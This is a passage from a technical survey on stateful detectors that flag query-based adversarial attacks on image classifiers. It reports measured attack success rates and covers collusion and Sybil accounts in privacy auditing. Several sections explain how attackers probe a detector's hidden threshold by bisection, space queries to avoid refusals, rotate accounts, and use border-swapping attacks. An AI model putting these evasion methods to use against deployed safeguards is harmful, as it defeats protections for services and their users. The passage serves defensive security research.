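Chen and colleagues built the first stateful detector in 2019. To compare images, they trained an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into 256 numbers. Similar-looking images should get similar numbers. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

The encoder learned from two kinds of pairs: a photograph with an altered copy of itself, and two different photographs. If *e* and *e′* are the encoder's outputs for a pair, training made these quantities as small as possible:

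- for a photograph and its altered copy, ‖*e* − *e′*‖²
- for two different photographs, max(0, 10 − ‖*e* − *e′*‖²)

This pulls altered copies together and pushes different photographs apart until they are at least √10, or about 3.2, from each other.

When a new image arrives, the detector finds the 50 closest images from the same account and averages their distances. If the average is below the threshold, it flags the image. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that if someone sent all 50,000 training images in random order, the detector would flag 0.1% of them. They add that a real service may need a lower rate.

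Averaging the distance over more neighbours allows a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, because an innocent image may have one close neighbour by chance but rarely has 50. The gain levels off at around 50 neighbours. However, a detector that uses 50 neighbours can't flag anything until an account has sent 51 images.

After each ban, the attacker has to open a new account. Chen and colleagues ran two existing attacks unmodified, and both eventually succeeded on every image. The Boundary Attack, which moves along the model's decision boundary, needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. NES, which estimates gradients from random nearby images, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections.

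In both cases, that is one detection per 51 queries, the fastest rate this design allows. The detector recognized the attacks almost perfectly but still answered about 98% of their queries, so its protection depends on how much it costs to open a few hundred accounts.

### Matching pieces of an image

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) wanted to refuse suspicious queries themselves, whichever account sent them, which required comparing each image with everything the service had recently received. With a million small images stored, the encoder design took 12 seconds per query, compared with 0.05 seconds for the classifier itself.

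Their system, Blacklight, replaces the encoder with hashes. A secure hash function turns any input into a number that changes completely if the input changes at all, and nobody can practically work backwards from the number to the input. For a 32 × 32 colour image, Blacklight does the following:

1. Add a secret random offset to each of the 3,072 colour values, which run from 0 to 255, and sort the results into bins 50 wide.
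2. Write the bin numbers in one long row and slide a window of 20 along it, one place at a time. This gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
3. Hash each segment together with another secret value.
4. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
5. Refuse the query if more than 25 of the 50 also appear in any one stored fingerprint.

Similar images share most of their segments, so they also share most of their highest hashes. An outsider can't predict which segments those hashes come from. Looking up 50 hashes in a table takes about the same time however many fingerprints the table holds, so Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds per small image. A million fingerprints fit in 2 gigabytes.

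Sorting colour values into bins hides most tiny changes. If an attacker changes every colour value by one level out of 255, each value has about a 2% chance of landing in a different bin, so a segment of 20 values stays the same about two times in three. Roughly 30 of the 50 hashes still match, and Blacklight refuses the query. If every value changes by two levels, only about 20 hashes match and Blacklight accepts the query, although a person would hardly see either change. The standard version of NES uses noise of about a quarter of a level, which is small enough for Blacklight to detect easily.

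Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit on the chance that two images match in the first version of *Blacklight*. The limit is the chance that, of 50 hashes drawn at random from an image's 3,053, more than 25 also belong to the other image. If the images share 30% of their hashes, the limit is below 0.1%. At 50% it is 44%, and at 70% it is 99.8%. The match rates they measured on CIFAR-10 were close to this limit, so the detector goes from almost never matching to almost always matching over a fairly narrow range of overlap.

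PIHA, a 2023 design, uses a perceptual hash, which is a code meant to stay the same if a picture looks the same. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. PIHA blurs the image slightly, keeps only the hue of each pixel, and adds up the hues in blocks of 7 × 7 pixels. It then records how each block compares with its neighbours. Adding up 49 pixels cancels much of the random noise that an attack introduces. PIHA refuses an image if its hash is almost identical to a stored one.

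Perceptual hashes can easily match too many images, since they are usually used to find altered copies of a known picture. When Li and colleagues tested a common perceptual hash, dhash, as a detector, it flagged over 10% of innocent photographs from Flickr and 67% of video frames. PIHA uses a different hash and a strict threshold, so these figures don't apply to it directly.

### Results against attackers who did not adapt

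In early tests of Blacklight, Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on four image collections, with up to 100,000 queries per attempt, and no attempt succeeded. The attackers kept querying after refusals but did not try to avoid them. Without Blacklight, the same attacks succeeded on at least 89% of CIFAR-10 images. The zero success rate is weaker evidence for Blacklight where the attack was already weak, such as the label-only version of NES on handwritten digits, which succeeded only 1% of the time without a defence.

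For seven of the attacks, Blacklight refused over 96% of the queries, usually starting within the first eight. The Boundary Attack was harder to detect because it starts from a different photograph and approaches the original slowly. On three of the four collections, Blacklight refused only about 64% of that attack's queries. The attack still failed, even when it was allowed a million queries.

Feng reports a separate test with six attacks, each of which stopped at the first refusal. Blacklight again held every attack to a 0% success rate on three image collections. PIHA did the same in 13 of 18 combinations of attack and collection, but in the other five the attack success rate was between 14% and 39%. The Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random, was one of the attacks that got past PIHA. When it succeeded, it needed only about three queries, which gives a detector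 few earlier queries to compare.

Detectors for other kinds of data had mixed results. Li and colleagues adapted Blacklight to film reviews by hashing sequences of words, and it stopped all three attacks they tried, with a false positive rate of 0.49%. But Feng found that one unmodified attack, SurFree, succeeded 91% of the time against a detector for malware in industrial devices. *MalProtect* (2023) also found that earlier stateful detectors gave malware classifiers little protection. In most cases, attackers evaded them over 60% of the time. The paper's own detector kept evasion to about 18% at worst.

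We can infer little from these figures about attacks that respond to refusals. When Feng tested such attacks, the best succeeded almost every time against both Blacklight and PIHA.

### Choosing the threshold

A larger distance threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more innocent ones. Suppose each input is a single number, innocent inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an attacker repeatedly submits the same starting value plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If the detector flags anything within 2 of the starting value, it catches 95% of the attack queries, but two innocent inputs are also that close to each other about 4% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, only 1% of innocent pairs match, but the detector catches 38% of the attack queries.

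These small percentages add up because the detector compares each input with every stored input. With 100 stored inputs and a 1% chance of matching each one, an innocent query has a 63% chance of matching at least one. Image detectors can work because two unrelated photographs differ in thousands of numbers and are rarely close by accident.

Hooda and colleagues tried to prove how good the trade-off can be. Their simplest model is a detector that rounds each number to the nearest integer and flags exact matches. If the input is one number and the attacker's noise has standard deviation β, they show that

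detection rate ≤ 1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) × (1 − false positive rate),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The factor 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β)) is the chance that the noise exceeds 0.5 in either direction. For β = 0.5 it is 32%, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can catch at most 69% of the attacker's queries. For β = 1, it can catch at most 39%.

For an input of *d* numbers, their formula raises this factor to the power *d*. This gives the chance that *every* number moves by more than 0.5, although changing a single number can be enough to avoid an exact match. With thousands of numbers, the result is practically zero, so the formula shows only that detection can't exceed 100%.

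They also prove a limit for feature extractors in general, which depends on the size of the noise relative to the typical distance between innocent images. Li and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of photographs, and at such distances this limit, too, allows almost perfect detection.

Hooda and colleagues varied the noise and the threshold for Blacklight and PIHA, using collections of a million images. In every setting, catching more attack queries meant flagging more innocent ones, and larger noise made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did badly once the noise exceeded about 1% of the range of pixel values. But larger noise also gave the attacker a worse estimate of the gradient, so each step did less to fool the model. A detector that misses widely spaced queries can therefore still be useful if the attack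 fails when queries are that far apart.

Feng reports that lowering Blacklight's threshold for refusing an image from 25 matching hashes to 15 raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images.

The harm from false positives depends on whether the detector refuses a query or bans the account. Suppose a service receives a million innocent queries a day and one attack of 1,000 queries. Li and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs. At that rate, the detector would refuse 3,700 innocent queries, so even if it caught the whole attack, almost four in five refusals would hit innocent customers. A refused query is a nuisance to them, but losing an account could be serious, which is one reason Li and colleagues chose refusals over bans.

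A busier service would wrongly refuse more queries. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day. At the same rate of wrongful refusals, they would wrongly refuse 1.1 million images a day, and the rate would probably be higher because the store would contain far more images to match. Blacklight can clear its store every day or two to keep it small.

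### Stills from a fixed camera

Some innocent customers send images as similar to one another as those in an attack. A shop might send a classifier one picture a second from a fixed camera, and most of each picture would show the same floor and shelves.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on frames from YouTube videos of celebrities and found a false positive rate of 1.74%. But they first removed 33,227 of the 587,137 frames because they were identical to others. Blacklight would have flagged these repeats too, which would bring the rate to around 7%. A service could avoid refusing exact repeats by returning stored answers, since an attacker learns nothing from getting the same answer twice. People and cameras move in such videos, so the frames are easier to tell apart than stills from a fixed camera.

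In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (June 2026), Lee, Fang and Chang proposed a way to tell such customers from attackers. Their detector first groups similar queries using hashed segments, much as Blacklight does. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the detector looks at how the model's scores change over time.

The detector takes the label the model gave the first image in the group and tracks the score for that label through the later images. The score should go up and down at random in a series of camera stills, but it tends to drift in an attack because each query depends on earlier answers. The defender can use this test even if customers see only labels, because the model calculates the scores anyway.

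To detect a drift, the detector uses the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. In its simplest form, it uses only the correlation *r* between neighbouring scores and calculates

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) × *r*²/(*n* − 1)

for *n* scores. With 15 scores and *r* = 0.6, *Q* is about 6.6. Independent scores would give such a high value only about 1% of the time. With *r* = 0.3, *Q* is about 1.6, which would happen by chance about 20% of the time. The detector flags a group if the chance is below 2.5%.

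Lee, Fang and Chang compared their detector with Blacklight on four types of image sequence, using 100 sequences of each type and 50 images per sequence. They also tested a version of Blacklight that they had tuned for overall accuracy. The table gives the number of sequences flagged, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet.

| | Blacklight | Tuned Blacklight | Two-phase detector |
|---|---|---|---|
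| Attacks | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Noisy copies of one photograph | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Successive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Tuning Blacklight got rid of the false positives, but it then missed about half of the attacks. The scores let the two-phase detector avoid this trade-off, at least in this test. Zero false positives in 100 camera sequences is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The method also assumes that the scores of innocent stills don't drift, but they might if daylight faded or a car drove slowly into view.

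The detector did less well when attack queries were scattered among 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 camera stills. It wrongly flagged no innocent queries on CIFAR-10 but about 6% on ImageNet, where some photographs had similar backgrounds. Blacklight, with its default settings, wrongly flagged 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet. Few services could refuse even 6% of their customers' images.

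The two-phase detector also needs more queries to identify an attack. It identified attacks within 20 queries on average for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ImageNet, while Blacklight usually needs fewer than ten. Because it waits for 15 similar queries, it can't stop an attack that succeeds after three queries, as the Square Attack sometimes did against PIHA.

An earlier method, from 2022, also uses the model's scores. It flags an account if the two highest scores are nearly equal for many of the account's queries, which means the images lie close to a decision boundary. Lee, Fang and Chang object that an attacker who has reached the boundary has almost finished the attack and could switch to another account or a substitute model.

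### Attacks that need no queries

None of these detectors can catch an attacker who searches on a substitute model and sends the target only the result. Chen and colleagues measured how often this works by preparing examples on one CIFAR-10 model and sending them to another. With two methods of preparation, 74% and 59% of the examples caused some mistake. Getting the target to give a particular wrong label worked 19% of the time. An attacker who has several suitable photographs and doesn't care which wrong label he gets would therefore usually need only one or two attempts.

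To deal with this, they combined their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made for several other models. The two success rates fell to 14% and 16%, and the rate for a particular wrong label fell to 1%. But the model's error rate on ordinary photographs almost doubled, from 7.8% to 14.6%, so honest customers got more wrong answers.

A detector may be able to intervene if the attacker trains his substitute on the target's own answers. Some methods of copying a model create each new query by slightly altering an earlier one, so the detector can look for similar queries. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector called SEAT that can force an attacker to use as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. An attacker who trains his substitute on public data doesn't need to contact the target until he sends the finished adversarial example.

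Some attackers don't need a substitute. Chen and colleagues point out that if any misclassified image will do, an attacker can send different photographs until the model makes a mistake. Their classifier was right 92% of the time, so this would take about 13 attempts. The queries are ordinary photographs that look nothing like one another, so there is no reason for a detector to flag them.

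## What a detector's refusals reveal to an adaptive attacker

An attacker who needs many similar queries can learn from the ones the detector refuses. A database auditor that checks the actual records before refusing can give away protected data, such as which of four colleagues has the highest bonus. A stateful detector usually compares new inputs with stored ones without using the model, so its refusals don't depend on the label or the model's parameters. But they do show how close two inputs can be before the detector acts.

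Some detectors' refusals reveal more than their detection rule. The two-phase detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* bases its decisions partly on the model's scores, so a customer who sees only labels learns something from a refusal about scores that the service withholds. If a detector compares inputs across accounts, a refusal may also reveal that another customer sent a similar image.

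Audit Expert's rule can be public without harm because, when the confidential values can be any real numbers, the sums it permits never determine any one of them. A stateful detector offers no such guarantee about inputs slightly farther apart than its threshold, so an attacker who knows the threshold knows how far apart to space his queries. The defender could treat the threshold as a secret key, as Kerckhoffs's principle allows, but an attacker can infer it from the detector's responses.

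### Locating a hidden threshold

Suppose the distance between two images is a number from 0 to 1, and the detector refuses a query if its distance from a stored image is below a hidden threshold. The attacker first sends a query at distance 0.5 from a stored image. If the detector refuses it, the threshold is above 0.5; otherwise, it is 0.5 or lower. He then tests the midpoint of the remaining range, and each further query halves that range again.

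If the threshold is 0.3, the detector answers at 0.5, so the attacker learns that the threshold is no higher than 0.5. The detector then refuses at 0.25 and answers at 0.375, which puts the threshold between those two numbers. After ten responses, the remaining range is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 wide. No other method can guarantee a narrower range, because ten yes-or-no responses can form only 1,024 different patterns.

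An ordinary key takes longer to guess than a detector's threshold because a wrong guess doesn't show whether the right key is higher or lower. If the attacker could learn only whether each guess was exactly right, finding the correct threshold among 1,024 possibilities would take about 512 guesses on average.

The attacker can also keep the number of refusals low, which matters if he loses an account with each one. If at most two of *q* responses are refusals, there are 1 + *q* + *q*(*q* − 1)/2 possible patterns. For *q* = 45 that is 1,036, so 45 responses are enough to reach the same precision.

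The model leaves out several difficulties. One is that the attacker chooses an image, and the detector computes the distance in its own way. Blacklight, for example, counts matching hashes that depend on secret values, so the attacker can only choose how much noise to add and see how often the detector refuses. Blacklight switches from matching to not matching fairly abruptly, which makes this less of a problem.

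Every test query also enters the store, so a later query has to be far enough from all the earlier ones to avoid refusal. A hundred queries form 4,950 pairs, and one pair that is too close can cause a refusal. Other customers' images can also cause refusals, and the defender may change the threshold.

The model also equates the detector's distance with the true distance, although detectors use quick approximations of similarity. Lee, Fang and Chang found they could get past Blacklight with little probing by exploiting how it splits an image into segments. An attacker who knows the detector's method this well has less need to find its threshold.

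Knowing the threshold doesn't give the attacker an adversarial example. The attacker still has to search for one with widely spaced queries, and Hooda and colleagues found that wide spacing makes the gradient estimate worse. Experiments are needed to show whether a search can still succeed at the distances a detector allows.

### The attacks of 2023

Chen and colleagues had already tested attackers who disguise their queries by rotating, shifting or brightening the image. Every version of NES disguised this way still triggered at least a hundred detections on average. These attackers altered their queries without learning from the responses.

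In 2023, Feng tested attacks that use the refusals. The attacks estimate from early responses how far apart queries must be to avoid refusal, then run an existing search at about that spacing, replacing queries that the detector still refuses. The study covered four detectors: Blacklight, PIHA, Chen and colleagues' encoder design, and the detector for malware in industrial devices. It adapted six known attacks and allowed each attempt 100,000 queries. The detectors ran throughout, and the attacks assumed nothing about which detector was running or whether there was one.

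The main comparison used 100 inputs for each combination of attack and detector. The table gives the results for Blacklight on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump and QEBA estimate the direction of the decision boundary from labels, while SurFree tries random directions.

| Attack | Success, unmodified | Success when replacing refused queries | Success when also adjusting the spacing | Average queries per success, spacing adjusted |
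|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square Attack | 0% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

Replacing each refused query with another was almost enough for SurFree. The other five attacks achieved little or nothing until they adjusted the spacing of their queries, so they depended on learning roughly where the detector's threshold lies. When Feng instead disguised the queries at random, as Chen and colleagues had done, only the Square Attack succeeded more than 5% of the time against any of the detectors tested. The disguises got queries past the detector but disrupted the attack's search.

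NES needs around 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence, and about 70% more to succeed against Blacklight. Feng points out that commercial services charge $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, so the extra queries cost less than a dollar. On ImageNet, where the images are larger, HopSkipJump succeeded half the time, with 27,620 queries on average, and Feng estimates the extra cost at about $18.

PIHA and the malware detector did no better. On every dataset, at least one of the six adapted attacks succeeded against each of them at least 99% of the time. However, the Boundary Attack succeeded only 38% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet.

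Feng then tried to repair Blacklight by lowering the number of matching hashes needed for a refusal from 25 to 15. This more than quadrupled the false positive rate, but all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time because they automatically spread their queries farther apart. Feng also tried other settings for Blacklight's hashing, chosen to keep false positives at 0.2%, but every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time.

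The attacks also succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA combined, which they treated as a single detector. When Blacklight's own hash was replaced with one of two other perceptual hashes, NES still succeeded 99% of the time against one and 96% against the other.

An early version for text was less convincing. It succeeded against Blacklight on 78% of film reviews but changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

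Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) later confirmed the main result in *AdvQDet* by running the same six adapted attacks against Blacklight. The attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 37% to 93% of the time on ImageNet.

### Detectors that catch attacks almost at once

Three newer detectors appeared to withstand the 2023 attacks. One of them, Wang and colleagues' AdvQDet, uses a learned encoder, as Chen and colleagues' detector did. Wang and colleagues built theirs from CLIP's image encoder and trained it on both ordinary and adversarial alterations. None of the six adapted attacks succeeded against AdvQDet, which detected them after about three queries on average.

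In another test, the attacker knew every detail of the detector, and it still flagged him within the first five queries. So learning the rule doesn't help an attacker much if he can't find useful queries that it permits.

The second detector, QPA, looks at the pattern of a whole series of queries. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query Provenance Analysis* that a detector leaks its threshold because it compares each query only with its closest match. QPA links every query to the most similar earlier ones and examines the resulting network. Attack queries spread out around one image and then move on to the next, while innocent queries are mostly scattered. The adapted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against QPA, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight. The third detector, GWAD, looks at how successive queries change.

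Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) tested these three detectors in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. They confirmed that the 2023 method fails against AdvQDet. The adapted Square Attack, with 700 queries per attempt, never succeeded, and only the first three queries went undetected. In the threshold model, this is like a refusal at every distance the attacker can use. He learns that the threshold is high, but not how to get past it. Against QPA, the same attack succeeded 4% of the time, and 7% after four more attempts.

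They then designed an attack that makes the queries look less alike. In each query, it replaces the border of the target picture with the border of a different photograph. It searches for a change to the middle of the picture and restores the original border at the end. The table shows the results against AdvQDet for 200 ImageNet photographs. The limit is the largest permitted change to any colour value, as a share of its range. A photograph counts as a success if any run up to that point succeeded.

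| Attack | One run, limit 5% | Ten runs, limit 5% | 22 runs, limit raised in steps to 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strengthened Square Attack | 14% | 24.5% | 49% |
| The changing-border attack | 21% | 39% | 75.5% |
| The same, with random cropping as a defence | 11% | 21.5% | 49% |

AdvQDet failed less badly at its original task than the 75.5% suggests. Wang and colleagues tested it with a limit of 5%, where the new attack reached 39%. The 75.5% came with a limit of 9%, which allows changes of about 23 levels out of 255, and these are easier to see. In a separate test with the ordinary Square Attack, the classifier got 4.5% of the photographs wrong on the first altered query, which no detector that compares queries could have prevented. The new attack also used the model's scores, and Ali and colleagues have not yet tested it with labels alone.

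The repeated runs are realistic only if the detector clears its records of earlier queries between runs. QPA does this every 24 hours, so 15 runs would take about two weeks. The changing-border attack succeeded against QPA on 34.5% of the photographs in one run and 87.5% after 15, again with the limit raised to 9%. QPA flagged only about 3% of the attack's queries.

QPA and GWAD were also vulnerable even to the standard Square Attack. It succeeded against QPA on 32.5% of photographs in one run when the limit applied to each colour value, but on only 1% when the limit applied to the overall size of the change, as in most of QPA's original tests. Against GWAD on CIFAR-10 with the 5% limit, it succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the detector flagged under 1% of its queries. Resistance to the 2023 method was therefore a poor guide to how these detectors would do against other attacks.

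Random cropping is a partial remedy. The service selects a random portion of each image and enlarges it to the original size. This removes some of the changing border, so the part that the queries share fills more of the image. Over the 22 runs, cropping raised the proportion of queries that AdvQDet flagged from 53% to 68% and lowered the attack success rate from 75.5% to 49%, the largest reduction Ali and colleagues found. With the 5% limit, cropping lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points in one run and 17.5 points over ten.

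An attacker can recover some of this loss with up to 5,000 queries and other adjustments, which raised the success rate of a single run against the cropped version from 11% to 17%. A random crop may also cut off part of the object that an innocent customer wants the model to identify.

### Delayed bans and random thresholds

The 2023 attacks depend on the attacker seeing when the detector refuses a query. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) calls this a strong assumption, since a service doesn't have to reveal its refusals.

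Chen and colleagues suggested banning an account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell exactly when the detector caught him. But he still learns from the ban that at least one query was too close to the others. If all the queries from one account were about equally far apart, he gets the same kind of response as in the threshold model, although it takes longer and he may lose an account.

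Meanwhile, the service has to keep answering, or the attacker will notice. If the encoder design banned accounts after an average of 101 queries instead of 51, the unmodified Boundary Attack would use up only about 146 accounts instead of 288.

A random threshold makes individual refusals harder to interpret. If the detector draws a new threshold uniformly between 0.4 and 0.6 for every query, it refuses queries at a distance of 0.45 three times out of four, those at 0.55 one time out of four, and those at 0.6 never. The attacker needs to know only the distance at which refusals become rare, not any particular threshold. If his search works at 0.55, he can get 1,000 answers from about 1,333 queries.

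The defender could raise the whole range, but would then refuse more innocent queries. The attacks in Feng's study already work despite some uncertainty, because they can tolerate a small share of refusals.

Lee, Fang and Chang tested a different form of hidden randomness. Their detector adds a secret offset to the colour values and sometimes rounds them up at random before comparing segments. The random rounding occasionally let through queries that were too similar, so the adapted HopSkipJump attack slightly underestimated the noise it needed to keep its queries far enough apart. On CIFAR-10, it chose changes of up to 13.7 levels per colour value, compared with 14.9 when the rounding was not random.

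Neither HopSkipJump nor the Boundary Attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, with or without random rounding, so the test can't show that randomness helped. It also used only 20 images from each collection, and zero successes out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 14%.

The attacks may also have been weaker than in other studies. In the same test, they never succeeded against ordinary Blacklight on CIFAR-10, whereas Feng had measured success rates of 82% and 98% for these two attacks, and Wang and colleagues had measured 100% for both. On ImageNet, the attacks in this test succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time.

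### Random errors in the responses

A defender could also make the responses unreliable by sometimes answering when the rule calls for a refusal and refusing when it doesn't. Suppose the detector in the threshold model flips each response independently with 20% probability. A single wrong response would make the attacker search the wrong half of the range, but he can test each distance several times and use the majority response.

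Each response is right with probability 0.8. The majority can only be wrong if the share of right responses is at most 0.5, which is 0.3 below its expected value. Hoeffding's bound, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that an average of *n* independent yes-or-no results falls short by this much:

Pr(majority wrong) ≤ exp(−2*n* × 0.3²) = exp(−0.18*n*).

The bound is about 0.0009 for *n* = 39 and slightly above 0.001 for *n* = 38. With 39 repeats at each of the ten steps, the attacker uses 390 responses instead of ten. The chance of a mistake in at least one of the ten steps is below 1%, so the attacker almost always gets the same precision as before.

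Hoeffding's bound overestimates the number of repeats needed. An exact binomial calculation shows that 21 repeats, or 210 responses in total, are enough to keep the error below 0.001. Both totals are small compared with the 100,000 queries that Feng allowed.

More frequent errors slow the attacker down further. If the detector flips 40% of its responses, the exponent becomes −0.02*n*, and the bound requires 346 repeats per step, or 3,460 in total. At 50%, the attacker learns nothing from the responses, but the detector is then refusing at random.

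Innocent customers would suffer long before that, because a detector that flips 20% of its responses refuses one in five harmless queries, about a hundred times Blacklight's usual false positive rate on small images. If the defender tolerates wrongly refusing only 1% of harmless queries, and flips refusals at the same rate, the attacker needs three repeats per step, or 30 responses instead of ten.

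The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. A detector could make the same random choice whenever it sees the same image, making repeats useless. The attacker can then use different images at the same distance, just as he can get around random refusals in databases by testing the same thing with different queries. He also has to prevent his queries from matching one another, which the threshold model does not account for.

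### Wrong labels in place of refusals

The service could answer a suspicious query with a random label instead of refusing it. This would mislead the attacker, who might not realize that the detector had caught him. Feng raises two objections to this option.

If a detector returns random labels instead of refusing, an attacker can recognize them from how they are distributed. When the labels of almost identical pictures suddenly jump between "frog", "lorry" and "ship", the attacker can infer that they are random and treat them as refusals.

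The other objection is that a random label can give the attacker the misclassification he wants. Suppose a website uses a classifier with ten labels to block forbidden pictures, and nine of the labels are harmless. An attacker uploads a forbidden picture, which the website blocks, and then uploads the same file again. The detector finds an exact match in its store and returns a random label, which is harmless nine times out of ten. If the label is harmless, the website publishes the picture. Feng calls this a "free" adversarial example.

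How serious this is depends on what the service is used for. If a website acts on each label immediately, a wrong label is itself harmful. If the attacker wants a picture that will fool the same model somewhere else, a random label is useless, because the model would still classify the picture correctly there. Wrong labels could also harm innocent customers, since someone who uploads a photograph again after a lost connection would probably get one.

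AdvQDet avoids the problem with exact repeats by returning the label it gave to the most similar stored image, so a user who resends a correctly labelled image gets the correct label again. Someone who sends many slightly different versions of a picture keeps getting the old answer. Wang and colleagues prefer this to refusing queries, limiting how many a user can send, perturbing the output or banning accounts. They argue that it gives the attacker no new information about the decision boundary and doesn't harm the user's experience.

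The second claim doesn't hold when different classes look alike. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on German traffic signs, using the threshold Wang and colleagues had chosen for those signs. Signs for a speed limit of 80 matched a stored image from another class 73% of the time, compared with 32% for signs for a limit of 30 and 0.5% for stop signs. A customer who submits a sign for 80 could therefore get the label for 60 without any warning, whereas after an open refusal he would at least know that he had no answer.

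The supplement to *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* reports an even worse result for photographs of skin. With a looser threshold, 97% of images of basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, matched images with non-cancerous labels. Returning the stored label would tell the user that a cancer is harmless. An attacker could also cause such mistakes by making sure a suitable lookalike is already stored.

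Returning a stored answer doesn't always hide the detection either. If the service returns detailed scores, two different images will almost never get exactly the same ones, so an exact repeat suggests that the answer was stored. If the service returns only labels, a repeat is weaker evidence, because similar images normally get the same label anyway.

Services that return scores can alter them to mislead attackers, but this has also failed against adaptive attackers. Fu, Luo and Guo (2026) found in *Dashed Line Defense* that such attackers could bypass even the leading defence of this kind that can be added to an existing model.

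Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested an attack that got past Blacklight without any signal that a query had been refused. It uses reinforcement learning, a method of improving decisions by trial and error, to adjust its search and its disguises according to the labels it gets back. Their own detector, which gives misleading answers, fully withstood the 2023 method, but they conclude that attackers who keep adapting will eventually bypass any such defence that doesn't adapt too.

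## Accounts, collusion and other users' privacy

A database curator or the operator of a stateful detector must choose whether to keep a separate query history for each user or one history for all of them. Separate histories fail when users share what they learn. With a single history, one user's queries affect the answers that others get, and a refusal can reveal to one user what another has sent.

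### Two users with one query each

Suppose an auditor keeps a separate query history for each user, and two colleagues want to know the female professor's salary. One asks for the department's salary total and the other for the nine men's total. Neither has asked anything before, so the auditor answers both, and the colleagues subtract one total from the other to get her salary, $89,000.

A proved guarantee doesn't help against collusion if the auditor applies its rule to each user separately. If each query must cover at least 100 people and share at most one person with any earlier query, a single user may need 198 queries to find one person's value. Two users working together need only one query each. One asks for the total for 101 people, the other asks for the total for the same people without the target, and the difference is the target's value. The two groups share 100 people, but the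 auditor allows both queries because it never compares queries from different users.

The two users may be the same person. In a Sybil attack, one party opens many accounts to look like many users. Checking customers' identities makes this harder, but it doesn't stop two real colleagues from sharing what they learn.

Noisy answers protect better against collusion, but the protection still weakens as more accounts collude. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* examines services that answer questions by searching an organization's documents and give each account its own differential privacy guarantee. If *k* accounts search the same documents and the service adds Gaussian noise when choosing what to retrieve, their joint privacy loss grows in proportion to √*k*. A hundred accounts that pool their results therefore cause roughly ten times the privacy loss stated in the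 guarantee for one account. If the guarantee for one account is ε = 0.5, the joint loss is about 5, and one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 148 instead of 1.6.

### Using up everyone else's answers

If all users share one query history, the auditor answers whichever colleague asks first and refuses the other, but any user can then exhaust the database for everybody. Under the overlap rule, a database of 1,000 records allows at most ten different queries, so a student who sends ten leaves no new queries for the rest of the university. Audit Expert allows more queries, but a script that sends 999 random sums has the same effect. A company that already has the statistics it needs might even do this on purpose, to keep them from its competitors.

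A curator can divide a privacy budget in advance. If the total is 1 and each of twenty researchers gets 0.05, the total privacy loss stays within 1 even if all twenty pool their answers. However, smaller shares make the answers less accurate. A researcher who spends a whole share on one count gets an answer that is off by more than 20 about 37% of the time. With the whole budget, the error would exceed 1 equally often.

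When the budget is divided among accounts, a Sybil attacker who holds five of the twenty gets a quarter of it. This is unfair to the other users, but the records stay protected. Dividing exact answers among users doesn't give the same protection, because two users' answers may be harmless separately but determine a salary when combined.

### A store for each account

Chen and colleagues' detector and the detector for industrial malware store each account's queries separately, while Blacklight and PIHA compare each query with those of all customers.

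Keeping a separate query store for each account makes detection easy to avoid. An attacker who changes accounts after every 50 queries never triggers Chen and colleagues' design, which needs 51 queries from one account to detect an attack. The unmodified Boundary Attack would need about 295 accounts to stay within that limit. The adaptive attacks that Feng tested in 2023 needed only about 2 to 21, depending on the attack. Feng considers the design trivially broken because fake accounts cost very little.

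A shared store closes this gap, because a new account doesn't give the attacker a clean history. He can still wait for the service to clear the store, but Feng cites an estimate by Blacklight's designers that the fastest successful attack would take about three years if the store were cleared once a day and the attacker waited each time. The estimate doesn't cover an attacker who makes his queries different enough from one another to avoid refusals, which is how Feng's attacks beat Blacklight without waiting.

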